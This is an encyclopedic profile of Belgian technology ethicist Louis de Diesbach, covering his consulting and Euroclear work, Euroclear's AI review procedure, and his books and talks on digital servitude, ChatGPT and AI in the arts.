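# Louis de Diesbach: career, books and public work of a Belgian technology ethicist

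## From strategy consulting to AI ethics at Euroclear

Louis de Diesbach is a Belgian author and speaker on the ethics of technology. He has worked as a consultant at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large strategy consultancy, and later at Euroclear, a Brussels-based company that transfers securities between buyers and sellers. Only one account gives his job title at Euroclear, which it lists as AI ethics specialist. He has written books in French on digital services, ChatGPT and AI in the arts, and has a column in a French-language technology podcast.

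He calls himself an *éthicien de la technique*, or technology ethicist, someone who examines what is right or wrong in how people design and use technologies. Ethicists don't need a licence, so the work behind the title varies from person to person. In *Technologie et création*, a note for the Belgian publishers' association ADEB, de Diesbach (2025) wrote that AI ethics should anticipate risks, such as a fall in authors' pay or a growing sameness in what they publish, set limits on uses that keep changing, and make sure that technology serves cultural diversity. He also asked the publishers who is responsible when an AI-generated work reproduces a bias or infringes a copyright.

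De Diesbach does not treat his job as taking sides on AI. According to Digital Lab's *Artificial Creativity*, the University of Liège's report on a public debate there, he said asking whether people are for or against AI is "probably the worst question". He said AI is sometimes great, citing two 2024 Nobel Prizes, but is also "clickwork", the online piecework that AI companies rely on for training data.

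AI governance is the set of rules, reviews and responsibilities by which an organisation decides which AI systems it may use and how. It differs from AI ethics, though job titles often combine the two. Someone in governance takes part in a procedure that can delay a project, while companies may ignore an ethicist's published criticism.

### Education

Published accounts of de Diesbach's studies are short. Freeman's *Who is Louis de Diesbach?* calls him a philosopher by training but names no degree. *At the crossroads of AI and Art*, the Brussels art fair BRAFA's announcement of a debate on AI, lists him as a speaker with the description "Solvay Brussels School and ethics & philosophy, ULB, technical ethicist, author". ULB is the Université libre de Bruxelles, the city's French-speaking university, and Solvay is its business school.

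That line could refer to degrees or to a position, but degrees seem likelier. In the same list, BRAFA gives another speaker, the media lawyer Jacques Englebert, the title "Professor ULB", and it would presumably have included an academic title for de Diesbach if he had one. Studies in management and philosophy would also suit someone who went into strategy consulting and wrote about ethics. But the fair gives no years or diploma names.

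It is less clear whether he ever taught or did research at the university. Freeman writes that he "collaborates" with it, but in the same sentence she uses that verb for Euroclear, which she elsewhere presents as his employer. The word could mean a lectureship or a single guest talk. She also calls him a researcher and mentions teaching, but doesn't name a course or an institution for either. He probably studied at ULB, but a post there remains unproven.

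### Boston Consulting Group

The evidence for his time at BCG is *Louis de Diesbach*, an undated podcast introduction from the IT services company delaware. It describes him as "a consultant at Boston Consulting Group and a passionate ethicist", but doesn't include his start or end date, rank, clients or the kind of project he worked on.

The wording suggests that de Diesbach worked on ethics in his own time rather than as part of his job. "Consultant" is his position, and "passionate ethicist" reads like a separate interest. The topics that delaware announces are the dilemmas AI creates in daily life, AI as a lever for social progress that leaves moral principles intact, and common misconceptions about the technology. None of them concerns BCG's clients or methods, which also suggests that ethics was separate from his job. This is thin evidence, since consultancies sell advice on responsible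 AI and he may have given some.

BCG did at least have a place for philosophers. Luc de Brabandère, who trained in applied mathematics and later took a doctorate in philosophy, is a senior advisor at the firm, according to *Luc de Brabandere*, his author page at the Swiss business school IMD. He and de Diesbach co-wrote *Bonjour ChatGPT*, a book about ChatGPT that the Belgian publisher Mardaga published on 26 March 2024. Neither the bookseller's record nor IMD's page mentions any work the two did together at BCG, though they may have met there.

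The dates of his public work are more certain than those of his salaried jobs. The credits of Trench Tech's *Guerre de l'information* (2024), a podcast episode recorded on 23 February, list him among the regular columnists a month before the ChatGPT book appeared. He was therefore commenting on technology regularly by early 2024 at the latest. He was still listed in Trench Tech's *Technofascisme* (2025), an episode from 4 September 2025.

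### The post at Euroclear

Freeman gives his position at Euroclear as "AI Ethics & Governance Senior Expert". She designs partnerships and events at Favikon, a company that ranks social media creators and sells tools for influencer marketing. Her profile of him is partly an advertisement, with a section on why brands should work with him. Favikon counted a rise in his following from 5,908 to 18,982 in sixteen months and placed him in the top 1% of LinkedIn creators in Belgium. These figures measure his reach and have no bearing on his standing as an ethicist. The job title deserves more trust than the praise around it, because a marketing writer has little reason to invent one and can easily copy it from a LinkedIn page.

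Her profile is undated, but she writes about 2026 in the future tense, so she most likely wrote it in 2025 or at the very start of 2026. He would have held the post by then. His start date is unknown, as is whether he was still there in late 2026.

The appointment is probable, but it rests on one promotional source, with no confirmation from de Diesbach or Euroclear. De Diesbach signed his note of 13 November 2025 as a technology ethicist and named no employer. Euroclear's *Artificial intelligence*, a public description of the company's AI work, does not mention him. These omissions are little evidence against the appointment, because people who speak on their own account often leave their employer out, and the only member of staff Euroclear names is Jacques Theys, its head of data, analytics, AI and reporting.

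### What Euroclear does, and where it uses AI

When an investor buys a bond, someone has to make sure that the bond reaches the buyer and the money reaches the seller. This step is called settlement, and Euroclear's main business is settling trades and then keeping the securities safe. In *Driving Innovation And Growth In European Capital Markets*, an undated Oliver Wyman podcast hosted by Patel and Dienerowitz, Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, compared the company to a digital notary for securities. Euroclear dates from 1968, employs about 6,000 people and serves more than 2,000 financial institutions. Every month it settles transactions worth roughly the world's annual economic output, and it holds about 41 trillion in assets (dollars in the transcript, euros in Oliver Wyman's summary).

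At that size, a small software fault can affect a great many trades. Urbain remarked that people usually ignore this part of finance until a crisis, as they did before 2008.

Her account of AI at the company was correspondingly careful. Euroclear had given Microsoft's assistant Copilot to all staff, partly to get them used to the technology, and had begun using AI to look for savings throughout its own processes. It planned to extend AI to clients after resolving early problems internally, though one client project was already under way. Buyer and seller each send settlement instructions, and if the two sets do not match, the trade may not settle on time. Euroclear was looking at AI that predicts which unmatched trades are likely to fail, so that clients' back offices can deal with those first. This becomes more important as markets move to "T+1", settlement one business day after the trade,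 which leaves staff less time to find and correct mismatches.

### How Euroclear reviews an AI system

Euroclear calls its procedure "AI Intake & Governance". It applies to every AI system and rests on five principles: security, compliance, transparency, accountability and privacy. Compliance includes readiness for the EU AI Act, which imposes heavier duties on riskier uses of AI. Euroclear publishes only an outline of the procedure. The tool that predicts failing trades can show what each step would involve, though the details of this example are illustrative and don't come from Euroclear.

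The procedure begins with intake. In corporate practice, this means a team registers its idea centrally, stating the system's purpose, the data it needs and who will be responsible for it. Intake matters more at Euroclear than it might elsewhere because the company is moving to what it calls a federated model for AI. In such a model, business departments usually run their own projects under common rules, so a central reviewer can only examine the projects they know about.

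Reviewers would next assess the prediction tool's risks. They would ask what happens when it misses a trade that then fails, or raises so many false alarms that staff stop reading them, and whether one client's trading data could leak into another client's results. They would also have to classify the tool under the AI Act. Software that ranks unmatched trades probably isn't high-risk under that law, but a system the same company used to screen job applicants would be, and would bring much heavier obligations.

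The team then designs controls to fit the risks. In the example, a back-office employee might still decide on each trade, the system might log its predictions for later checking, and access to the data might be restricted. Euroclear presents controls as part of system design, which is sensible because a log or a human decision point is much harder to add to a finished product.

The last step is a review by what the company calls "the right governance bodies", which must happen before deployment. The timing matters because a committee that first sees a system after clients depend on it has few options.

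Outsiders cannot tell how strict this process is in practice. Euroclear does not name the governance bodies, publish their criteria or say how many projects they have sent back or refused. Its outline also stops at deployment, so it is unclear who checks a system a year later, when the supplier may have updated the model or trading patterns may have changed. Supplier updates are a practical worry because Euroclear relies on Microsoft and other outside partners for much of its AI.

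### Urbain's philosopher, and who wrote the rules

Towards the end of the podcast's discussion of AI, Urbain said, without being asked, "We have just hired somebody who has a philosophy background." She explained that AI is more than a technological innovation because it is "changing a lot of things", and that Euroclear wanted to build compliance and ethics into its use of AI as soon as possible, for its staff and towards its clients.

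Compliance and ethics, mentioned together there, are different tasks. A compliance officer asks whether a use of AI meets the law and the company's own rules. Many uses that do still raise questions, such as how closely software should track the pace at which employees work, or how much to tell a client about an automated prediction. A philosophy graduate has no special authority over the answers, but has practice in analysing such questions when no rule decides them. Earlier in the conversation with Patel and colleagues, Urbain had described Euroclear's culture as an engineer's, very analytical and sometimes "a little bit binary", and said she wanted people to be more at ease with shades of grey. She did not connect this with the hire, though it makes the choice easier to understand.

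She named nobody, and although de Diesbach fits her description, so would anyone else with a philosophy degree who joined the company at about that time. The timing does not narrow it down much, because Urbain has been chief executive since May 2024 (Du Chenne, 2025, *Euroclear and tomorrow's capital markets trades*) and "just" could refer to any month after that. Freeman does not mention the remark, despite having good reason to cite a chief executive's endorsement.

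There is also no evidence that he wrote Euroclear's rules. A Euroclear manager told The Banking Scene, a publication for bankers, that governance was "one of the first things we did" on generative AI, and that the company had brought together legal, compliance, ethics, business and technology staff who would not normally have talked to one another. Copilot was already on every employee's computer when Urbain spoke of her new recruit, so the governance work had probably begun before de Diesbach arrived. The principles of transparency and accountability resemble the questions he put to the publishers, but they appear in almost every corporate AI policy, so they don't indicate who wrote Euroclear's.

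## The books on digital submission and on ChatGPT

De Diesbach published *Liker sa servitude* in 2023 and *Bonjour ChatGPT* in 2024, probably while he was working as a consultant. A short biography on be.brussels, the official website of the Brussels region, gives both dates and still calls him a consultant. It accompanies a conference he led, "AI, what ethics, what impact?". According to the same biography, he graduated from the Solvay Brussels School and has a master's degree in ethics and philosophy, so the BRAFA line about Solvay and ULB did refer to degrees.

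### *Liker sa servitude*

In French, *liker* means to click "like" on a social network, so the title roughly means "Liking one's servitude". It points to what might be called digital submission, in which people accept digital services that track, steer or bind them, though nobody forces them to sign up. The title would also remind a French reader of the *Discours de la servitude volontaire*, Étienne de La Boétie's sixteenth-century essay on why people obey tyrants.

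The biographies that event organisers publish name the book but don't summarise it. Its title shows the subject but reveals little about de Diesbach's answer, so it remains uncertain how closely he follows La Boétie. According to his biography in *What will artists refuse to give AI ?*, an event announcement from The Merode, a Brussels members' club, his interest in the subject began with business. He has been interested in the questions technology raises for companies for more than ten years and wants everyone to be able to engage with them.

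Others had connected La Boétie with digital life before him. In 2016 Éditions FYP published Philippe Vion-Dury's *La nouvelle servitude volontaire* ("The New Voluntary Servitude"), whose title makes the connection more openly. Ménissier (2021), a political philosopher who holds a chair in ethics and AI at Grenoble Alpes University, started from La Boétie's concept and asked what a free life could be in a society run with algorithms. By then French writers were using both "digital servitude" and "voluntary servitude", but they didn't agree much on what either term covered.

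It is fair to ask of any book with this title whether the old idea of voluntary servitude applies to information technology. The philosopher Fourneret (2016) examined that question in detail in *Existe-il une structure de servitude volontaire dans les technologies de l’information*, seven years before de Diesbach's book came out.

### What La Boétie argued

La Boétie is thought to have written his essay at sixteen or eighteen. He argues that people's obedience creates a ruler's power, though we tend to suppose that the power comes first. A tyrant has two eyes, two hands and one body, like the least of his subjects, and could never hold down thousands of people who refused to help him.

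La Boétie writes that the tyrant "enslaves some by means of others". Some people help him because they profit from it. Four or five men keep him in power and hold the country for him, and they gain from what they do in his name. Domination then spreads downwards, because people who submit to someone above them can often dominate someone below.

Habit keeps the rest obedient. The first generation to lose its freedom usually loses it to force, but later generations have known nothing else and do willingly what their parents did under constraint. La Boétie thought this went against human nature, because people are meant to live free but forget it after a long servitude.

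La Boétie also listed entertainments, such as theatres, games, gladiators and strange beasts, as the bait ancient rulers used to draw their subjects into servitude. Spectacles cost a ruler less than soldiers and don't destroy what he wants to keep.

His remedy is for people to stop serving the tyrant. If obedience keeps the tyrant in power, they don't need to attack him.

### How well the comparison fits

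Fourneret finds habit, entertainment, and some people enslaving others in digital life too. He thinks La Boétie's essay helps to explain how people come to accept technologies that exploit them. But the parallel is weakest on the point La Boétie cared about most.

Habit is the easiest to recognise. A smartphone is also a camera, a diary, a train ticket and a bank counter, and its owner carries it everywhere. Fourneret remarks that being reachable at every moment ends up making people unavailable, and that they hardly notice the change any more. But in La Boétie's account the first generation lost its freedom through violence, whereas the first users of social networks came because they liked what they found.

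Some of Fourneret's examples of habit are also hard to call "voluntary". He mentions couriers who scan a barcode for each parcel and hospital staff who work with computerised records. A courier who refuses to scan loses the job. That may well be subjection, but it is the ordinary kind between employer and employee, so it doesn't raise La Boétie's puzzle about willing obedience.

Fourneret's best example is car-sharing. Someone freely chooses to book a seat through BlaBlaCar, a French platform that puts drivers in touch with passengers, and travels for less than the train would cost. In return, Fourneret writes, the platform receives a great deal of information about how that person lives, which is then sold to other companies. In his view, passengers believe they are in control because they decided on every step, so they don't ask what led them to want the service or what has happened to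 the line between private life and merchandise. This example comes closest to the puzzle in de Diesbach's title, since nobody has threatened or even pressed the passenger.

This may not amount to servitude. Many people would knowingly trade a record of their journeys for a cheaper ticket, and a bargain with a hidden downside still falls short of servitude. The charge is stronger when leaving is hard. Fourneret also argues that although nobody has to use digital tools, they are so widespread that avoiding them is practically impossible, and that a handful of companies supply most of them.

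La Boétie's account of entertainment applies to social networks with an adjustment. In the Rome he describes, the ruler paid for the games, whereas social network users entertain one another while the company provides the platform and sells the advertising. Fourneret describes people who photograph themselves in front of a landscape and then value the visit by the comments they receive, which are nearly always flattering.

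La Boétie's remaining claim is that the tyrant enslaves some people by means of others. Fourneret admits that domination is harder to see here because there is no prince, though he names Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple as candidates. His main example is the RFID chip, a radio tag as small as a grain of rice that can be hidden in a product and used to trace its buyer. This is surveillance from above, whereas La Boétie was describing subjects who help the tyrant control others, so the example doesn't fit a shopper who is unaware of the chip.

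Facebook's News Feed, an example Fourneret takes from the researchers Serge Proulx and Mary Jane Kwok Choon, would have served him better. The software sends each update from a user's profile to that user's contacts. They click "like" or comment, which prompts others to react, so users keep one another on the site with little effort from the company. The word *liker* also refers to this mechanism. The comparison with La Boétie's helpers is still only partial, because they gained power over other people, which someone who clicks "like" does not.

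Proulx and Kwok Choon's other example, Beacon, collected details of what Facebook users bought on partner websites and put them to commercial use. Facebook closed Beacon in 2009, after protests and a lawsuit from its users. This suggests that many of them had never knowingly accepted such exposure, whereas Fourneret says most people do. Some of what looks like willing servitude is probably ignorance, which should be remedied by disclosure and the right to refuse.

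### Fourneret's reservations, and a possible reply

Fourneret limits the comparison without rejecting it. He warns against anachronism, since La Boétie's political questions were not ours and technology companies are not bloodthirsty tyrants. He also worries that talk of servitude leads to general hostility to technology and hides its benefits. For example, doctors can monitor patients with diabetes or heart failure remotely, and floor sensors can detect when an elderly person living at home has fallen.

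These examples also show why La Boétie's remedy, to stop serving, doesn't work as well with digital technology. His subjects lost nothing worth having, but a heart patient who gives up remote monitoring may lose a good deal, and someone who quits a social network alone loses touch with people while the company continues as before.

De Diesbach could easily accept both warnings. He declined to be for or against AI at the debate in Liège, so he is hardly hostile to technology. His title doesn't imply that anyone is a tyrant either, because its verb describes something the user does.

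Fourneret's last reservation is more contestable. He holds that the trouble lies in how people use digital tools, not in the tools themselves. He borrows the Greek word *pharmakon*, which means both remedy and poison, from the philosopher Bernard Stiegler to argue that a technology, like a medicine, helps or harms depending on how people use it.

An example in his own article counts against this. He cites the writer Matthew Crawford on toys that children "design" with a computer program. A child picks a teddy bear's look, colours and clothes and feels they are creating something, but the software's designers have already thought of every option. However well a child uses the program, its design limits them to those options. A feed that spreads each update automatically also limits its users by design.

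De Diesbach probably leans towards the opposite view from Fourneret. be.brussels describes him as interested in how technology shapes our values and behaviour, which implies that the tool influences the user, though one line of biography is not enough to establish his whole theory. The difference matters in practice, because if the problem is bad use, the solution is to educate users, whereas if design causes part of the harm, companies are accountable for it and regulators can address it.

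Fourneret's own proposals fall between the two. He wants critical thinking to be a full part of the training of engineers and technicians, who will design the next tools. He recognises that individuals often lack the technical skill to protect their data, and he looks to politics for solutions, although he thinks common rules cannot be imposed on the whole world. The European Union has since passed a good deal of legislation on data and AI, so his picture of timid politicians is partly out of date, at least in Europe.

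### *Bonjour ChatGPT* and de Brabandère's part in it

The second book, by de Brabandère and de Diesbach, came out about sixteen months after ChatGPT's launch. It is a 160-page paperback that has circulated under two subtitles. The one on Goodreads translates as "Ethics, anthropomorphism and the human future in the age of artificial intelligence and conversational robots", and the one on the bookseller's page is "How artificial intelligence changes our relationship with others".

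It is doubtful that Luc de Brabandère co-wrote the book. The bookseller lists both him and de Diesbach as authors, but the publisher's summary on the same page refers to "l'auteur" (the author) in the singular. The biographies from be.brussels and The Merode credit de Diesbach and don't mention a co-author.

A preface would explain all of this. Booksellers' databases often list all of a book's contributors together, and a first chapter or a few opening pages by a well-known philosopher of business would help a younger author. This is a guess, but it fits the evidence better than equal authorship does.

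The summary begins with ChatGPT's growth to more than a hundred million users within a few weeks, then turns to how such systems will change people's relations with robots and with one another. De Diesbach approaches these questions through anthropology, history, culture, psychology, ethics and philosophy. Such a wide range in 160 pages suggests an essay for general readers that introduces many subjects without going far into any of them.

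### Treating a chatbot as a person

The summary centres on "our need to humanise these new technologies". The technical word for this is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human feelings, thoughts or intentions to something that is not human. In *Anthropomorphisme*, Nahon, Khamassi and colleagues describe it as a natural and common tendency, probably with evolutionary causes, that people show towards natural phenomena and animals as well as machines.

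If they are right, the habit is older than ChatGPT, but a chatbot is especially likely to trigger it because it answers in sentences and most of us have only ever had conversations with people. A warning on the screen ("you are talking to a machine") would also have limited effect, since users may read it, believe it and still react as they did before.

However, "humanise" can mean several things, and an argument about chatbots depends on which one is meant. Someone who types "bonjour" to ChatGPT may simply be polite out of habit, which is harmless. Someone else may mistakenly believe that the system understands or cares, and a clear explanation might correct that belief. A third person may believe nothing of the sort and still turn to it every evening for comfort. This could become a dependence that an explanation would not change, since the person already knows the facts.

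In his summary, de Diesbach writes of a *need* to humanise, which is a stronger claim than a tendency. We can see a face in a cloud without needing anything from it, whereas a need suggests that people lack something and that the machine supplies it, or seems to. This is plausible for a lonely user but much less so for someone who wants a spreadsheet formula, and many chatbot conversations are practical requests like that.

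The summary also leaves open whether a boundary between humans and technology remains. It is easy to confuse whether machines really have come to resemble us, in understanding or perhaps in feeling, with whether we still treat them differently. We could stop treating them differently in daily life even though they remained fundamentally unlike us. That would be the more worrying case, because people would be giving their trust and affection to something that could not return them.

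The bookseller's subtitle goes further and states that AI changes our relationship with *others*. Someone who grows used to a chatbot that is always patient and never needs anything in return could start to find friends demanding. But a chatbot could also help a shy person, who might use it to rehearse a difficult conversation before having it with a colleague.

Philosophy can distinguish these possibilities but cannot show how common each is. Surveys alone would not settle this either, because lonely people may be more likely both to humanise a chatbot and to rely on it, so loneliness could explain why the two occur together. A convincing test would randomly assign people to a warm, personal chatbot or a neutral one, follow them for some weeks, and measure how much they relied on it and how much time they spent with other people. The publisher's summary cites no experiment of this kind,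 so its claim about our relationships is best read as a reasonable hypothesis.

The subject connects with that of the first book. La Boétie explained obedience by profit, habit and amusement, and a chatbot that people treat as a companion adds attachment. People can delete an application when they tire of it, but if it has come to feel like a friend, deleting it may feel like a betrayal. The company then has a hold on its customer that no contract could provide.

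### Reception and a third book

The books raised de Diesbach's public profile more visibly than his critical reputation. According to his be.brussels biography, he works regularly with the Belgian newspapers *L'Écho* and *La Libre Belgique* and with *Le Temps* in Switzerland. His speaker biography for The Merode's *Beyond AI*, an event on ethics, society and human connection, mentions the books. Neither biography mentions a prize.

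The Merode also calls him a PhD candidate but does not name a university or subject. A doctorate in progress would explain why Freeman describes him as a researcher, and possibly why she says he "collaborates" with ULB.

His third book, *Faussaires algorithmiques* ("Algorithmic Forgers"), appeared with the French publisher l'Aube in 2026. Its subtitle is the question of whether artificial intelligence will replace artists. The Liège debate on 20 May, which Digital Lab organised with the newspaper *Le Soir*, was about this book. De Diesbach was already working on the subject the previous November, when he told Belgian publishers that AI was affecting even the way we define originality and the author.

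## Speaking to publishers and podcast listeners

De Diesbach gave his talk to the publishers' association ADEB on 13 November 2025, six months before the Liège debate on his third book. In the short note that goes with the talk, *Comment concilier innovation et éthique ?* ("How to reconcile innovation and ethics"), de Diesbach (2025) wrote that AI dates from the 1950s, but that generative systems such as ChatGPT and the image generators Midjourney and DALL·E have radically changed its impact. Auction houses had sold works "co-created" by machines, and generated images had won art prizes. He thought that in publishing, AI called into question the place of translators and illustrators, and even the value of intellectual work.

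### Generation, creation and intention

De Diesbach divides the making of a work of art into three stages. Generation is the production of the text, image or melody, and he grants that AI can excel at this. Creation covers the ideas, styles and variations that an artist tries out. AI can help here too, as a brush or editing software does, though AI depends on its training data. Intention is the artist's project, the wish to say something through the work, to address an audience or to mark a period. He argues that a machine can't supply this, because it doesn't choose to upset conventions or bear witness to an emotion.

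He lists generation first but calls it the last step of a far more complex process, so an artist would normally go through the stages in reverse.

A book cover, which is not de Diesbach's own example, shows how the scheme works. An art director needs a cover for a crime novel set in Brussels. Her intention is to suggest the victim's loneliness and reach people who don't usually buy crime fiction. She asks a chatbot for motifs and chooses one of its suggestions, an empty tram, so AI has had a share in the creation. An image generator then produces forty images of trams, and she picks one. By de Diesbach's standard, the cover still has a human author because the reason for it came from her.

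The case is less clear if she types "crime novel, Brussels, bestseller" and takes the first image. She intended to have a cover by Friday, but he means more than that by intention. He doesn't say how much more, and a publisher would need to know, since many commercial covers fall between the two cases. Readers couldn't tell which method she used, because both could produce the same picture.

Intention doesn't always come first, either. The art director might notice a face reflected in the window of the twentieth tram and realise that the cover should be about that. De Diesbach could reply that the face got there by chance and she saw what it meant. This is a good reply as long as the tool has no consistent slant. Digital Lab reported that at the Liège debate, Xavier Counasse of *Le Soir* said AI differs from a painter's brush because users don't fully control it and it could influence the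 work ideologically. A generator that draws every detective as a man in a raincoat would be a mild example.

The scheme also does little for the illustrator who would otherwise have painted the cover. The art director still supplies the human intention, but the illustrator has lost a commission. Translators fit the scheme awkwardly because much of their skill goes into conveying someone else's intention. Even if art needs people, it may not need as many of them, and nobody may be willing to pay them.

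### Three questions without rules

De Diesbach put three questions to cultural businesses. One was who is responsible for what AI produces. If the tram on the cover closely resembles a living illustrator's painting, the illustrator could blame the art director who chose it, the publisher who printed it or the company behind the generator.

He also asked how to guarantee transparency and fairness when artists and publishers control neither the training data, much of which is copyrighted, nor the process that turns it into new images. In the example, the publisher can't check whether the painting was in the training data, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible.

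Finally, De Diesbach asks which safeguards would stop AI from standardising styles, pushing creators to the margins or turning culture into an industrial product. Styles can become standardised even if nobody makes a bad decision. Ten publishers may each choose a good cover from the same generator and end up with novels that look alike. He refers to Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, the German philosophers who criticised the "culture industry" in the 1940s, and fears that AI could speed up the reduction of art to a commodity. Adorno and Horkheimer were writing about film and radio, among other things, so the pressure towards sameness is older than AI, and thriller covers already resembled one another well before AI could generate them.

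He offered the publishers no rules to go with these questions, such as a contract clause, a label or a limit on any particular use. That is reasonable for a talk, and publishers know their contracts better than he does, but a few rules would have been easy to sketch. A publisher could ask illustrators to declare when they use a generator, or buy only from suppliers who agree to pay if a copyright claim succeeds. In Liège, Olivier Van Hee of the Fédération Wallonie-Bruxelles, the public authority for French-speaking culture in Belgium, came closer to a rule by saying that the problem arises when someone falsely presents a work as made without AI.

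### Whether audiences resist

De Diesbach says a work acquires its meaning only when it meets an audience and a period. He also claims that the public often resists purely algorithmic works, just as people resist a machine-written fan letter or love letter. He cites no study for this, and two of his own examples are evidence against it, since somebody bought the works at auction and juries awarded the prizes.

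Those cases aren't decisive, because a jury may not know how an entrant made an image and a buyer may simply want a curiosity. But they suggest that resistance depends on what people know about a work as well as on what they see, since people can't object to a picture as machine-made if they think a painter made it. A fair test would show the same picture to two groups and tell only one of them that AI had made it. Lower ratings from the group that was told would support de Diesbach. Equal ratings would suggest that people care less about another person's intention than he supposes.

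The love letter is a persuasive comparison, but it is a special case. Désirée Lim, a philosopher at Pennsylvania State University, chose a similar one, the AI-written apology, for a keynote lecture scheduled for 20 October 2026 in Freiburg. In her abstract in the Freiburg Institute for Advanced Studies' workshop announcement, *Sustainability and Technology*, she writes that people often react to AI-generated messages with anything from disgust to disappointment. She concludes that communicating through AI erodes our ability to understand each other as authentic subjects.

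In Lim's example, people resent the person who used AI to apologise. An apology or a love letter should express what one particular person feels about us, and the sender has avoided the effort of expressing it. Readers probably expect such personal expression, at least in part, from a memoir or a book of poems, but not from a cookbook. Resistance therefore probably varies a good deal between genres, and de Diesbach's claim is most plausible for books whose readers want to hear from a particular person.

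He also limits the claim to the present, writing that "today" people want to meet others and their intentions, not the machine. La Boétie's point about habit suggests that readers who grow up with generated text may not mind it.

### The stochastic parrot and a disproof

De Diesbach closes with Picasso's remark that computers are useless because they can only give answers, and with the phrase "stochastic parrot". The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors introduced the phrase in 2021 to criticize language models, which they said string words together by probability without understanding them. De Diesbach applies it to AI in general, writing that AI doesn't create from nothing but "recomposes".

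This became harder to maintain six months after the talk. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a square with sides of one unit give four such pairs, and tilting the square into a rhombus made of two equilateral triangles gives five. Erdős believed that even in the best arrangements, the number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the model's disproof.

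The model can't have repeated the disproof from its training data, because nobody had found one in eighty years. It surely used some known techniques, and someone who calls it a parrot could answer that it recombined them. But mathematicians also recombine known techniques, and novelists work with other people's words and often their plots. The disproof is a counterexample if "recomposing" means rearranging existing works. A definition broad enough to cover anything built from known parts would also cover what artists do, so it wouldn't distinguish them from the machine.

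None of this shows that a model can write a good novel. Experts can check whether a proof is right but have no comparable test for a poem. De Diesbach may not need the claim about recombination. In Liège, he cited the 2024 Nobel Prizes as a case of AI at its best and added that the chemistry prize had gone to someone who "isn't even a chemist", so he accepts that AI can contribute to discoveries.

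The proof doesn't affect his claim about intention. Erdős asked the question, generations of mathematicians thought it worth answering, and the model answered it. This fits Picasso's remark, except for the word "useless". De Diesbach uses "intention" to mean wanting to say something to someone, and the proof gives no sign that the model wanted to.

He gives little argument for it, though, and simply states that a machine cannot have an intention of its own. Dominique Mangiatordi, another speaker in Liège, offered a possible reason when he said that AI has no emotions, unlike a tennis player, who can greatly enjoy a hard-fought match that he lost. If this is the reason, de Diesbach would have to show that artistic intention requires feeling, and some artists plan their work quite coldly. He might do better to define intention by responsibility, since an author, unlike a generator, answers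 for a choice to readers and, if necessary, in court. That would also connect the three stages with his question to publishers about who is responsible.

### "La Tech Entre les Lignes"

De Diesbach has a column called "La Tech Entre les Lignes" ("Tech Between the Lines") on Trench Tech, a French podcast about technology's effects on society. The show features long interviews and short columns by regular contributors. An undated listing in the podcast directory Rephonic shows 273 episodes and a rank of 66th among technology podcasts in France on Apple's chart.

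The Trench Tech credits that name de Diesbach as a columnist, including those of the episodes from 4 September and 28 November 2025, list the whole team, regardless of who speaks in the episode. The team had eight columnists by late 2025. The column was "Mémoire Vive" in the September episode and "Elles font la Tech" in the November one, so he probably isn't heard in either. The episode from 7 November 2024 was a live debate about whether AI has a stabilising or destabilising effect. It includes about nine minutes in which the columnists "put on their show", and he may have taken part. He clearly belongs to the team, but how often he speaks is uncertain.

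Even so, the November 2025 episode is close to his own interests. Its guest, Apolline Guillot, editor-in-chief of the magazine *Philonomist*, discussed how AI affects people's work and identity, including "Promethean shame", the inferiority people feel when they compare themselves with machines. De Diesbach had offered a kind of answer two weeks earlier, when he told the publishers that machines have an answer for everything and that people should cultivate what machines can't reproduce, such as asking questions, doubting and giving things meaning.

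Listeners could easily credit de Diesbach with a podcast episode that isn't his, because its theme is very near that of the ADEB talk. The episode uses a short story by the Austrian writer Joseph Roth to explore the line between authenticity and artifice, and warns that people could lose their taste for creating. Rephonic's listing places it in "Mémoire Vive", a column that Trench Tech credits to Laura Sibony.

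### Conferences, press and the university

His conference work is easier to trace in Belgium than in France. Digital Lab's *AI Conferences* lists him as a keynote speaker in a series that the Liège organisation launched in 2024 and holds in various Walloon cities. Another speaker was Luc Julia, one of the creators of the voice assistant Siri. Each event combines a keynote, a panel and smaller expert-led discussions for organisations that want to use AI. De Diesbach's talk is undated, but Digital Lab last updated the list on 16 April 2026, so the talk was probably separate from the debate in May.

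His press work is harder to date because Freeman gives no titles for the articles she mentions. She says more about his LinkedIn posts, where he discusses what Heidegger or Foucault can contribute to thinking about technology one day and jokes about artistic failure the next.

His connection with ULB is better documented. *L'intelligence artificielle au regard de la recherche sur les transformations socio-écologiques*, an announcement from the university's institute for socio-ecological transformations (iiTSE), lists him as a confirmed speaker at a study day on AI and gives his affiliation as CEESE. CEESE appears to be a research centre at the Solvay Brussels School, since iiTSE's *Doctoral training course on and for socio-ecological transformations* (2025) gives both affiliations for another CEESE member, Marek Hudon. De Diesbach therefore seems to have a research affiliation at ULB alongside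 his post at Euroclear. The Merode calls him a PhD candidate, so he is probably writing his thesis at CEESE, but this doesn't establish that he teaches there.

The study day was about the social and ecological impact of large language models, which took him beyond his ADEB note to the publishers, where he left out AI's environmental costs. The organisers invited researchers who wanted to understand the technology first and then "perhaps" form an opinion. The announcement ends with "26 12 01", which probably means 1 December 2026.
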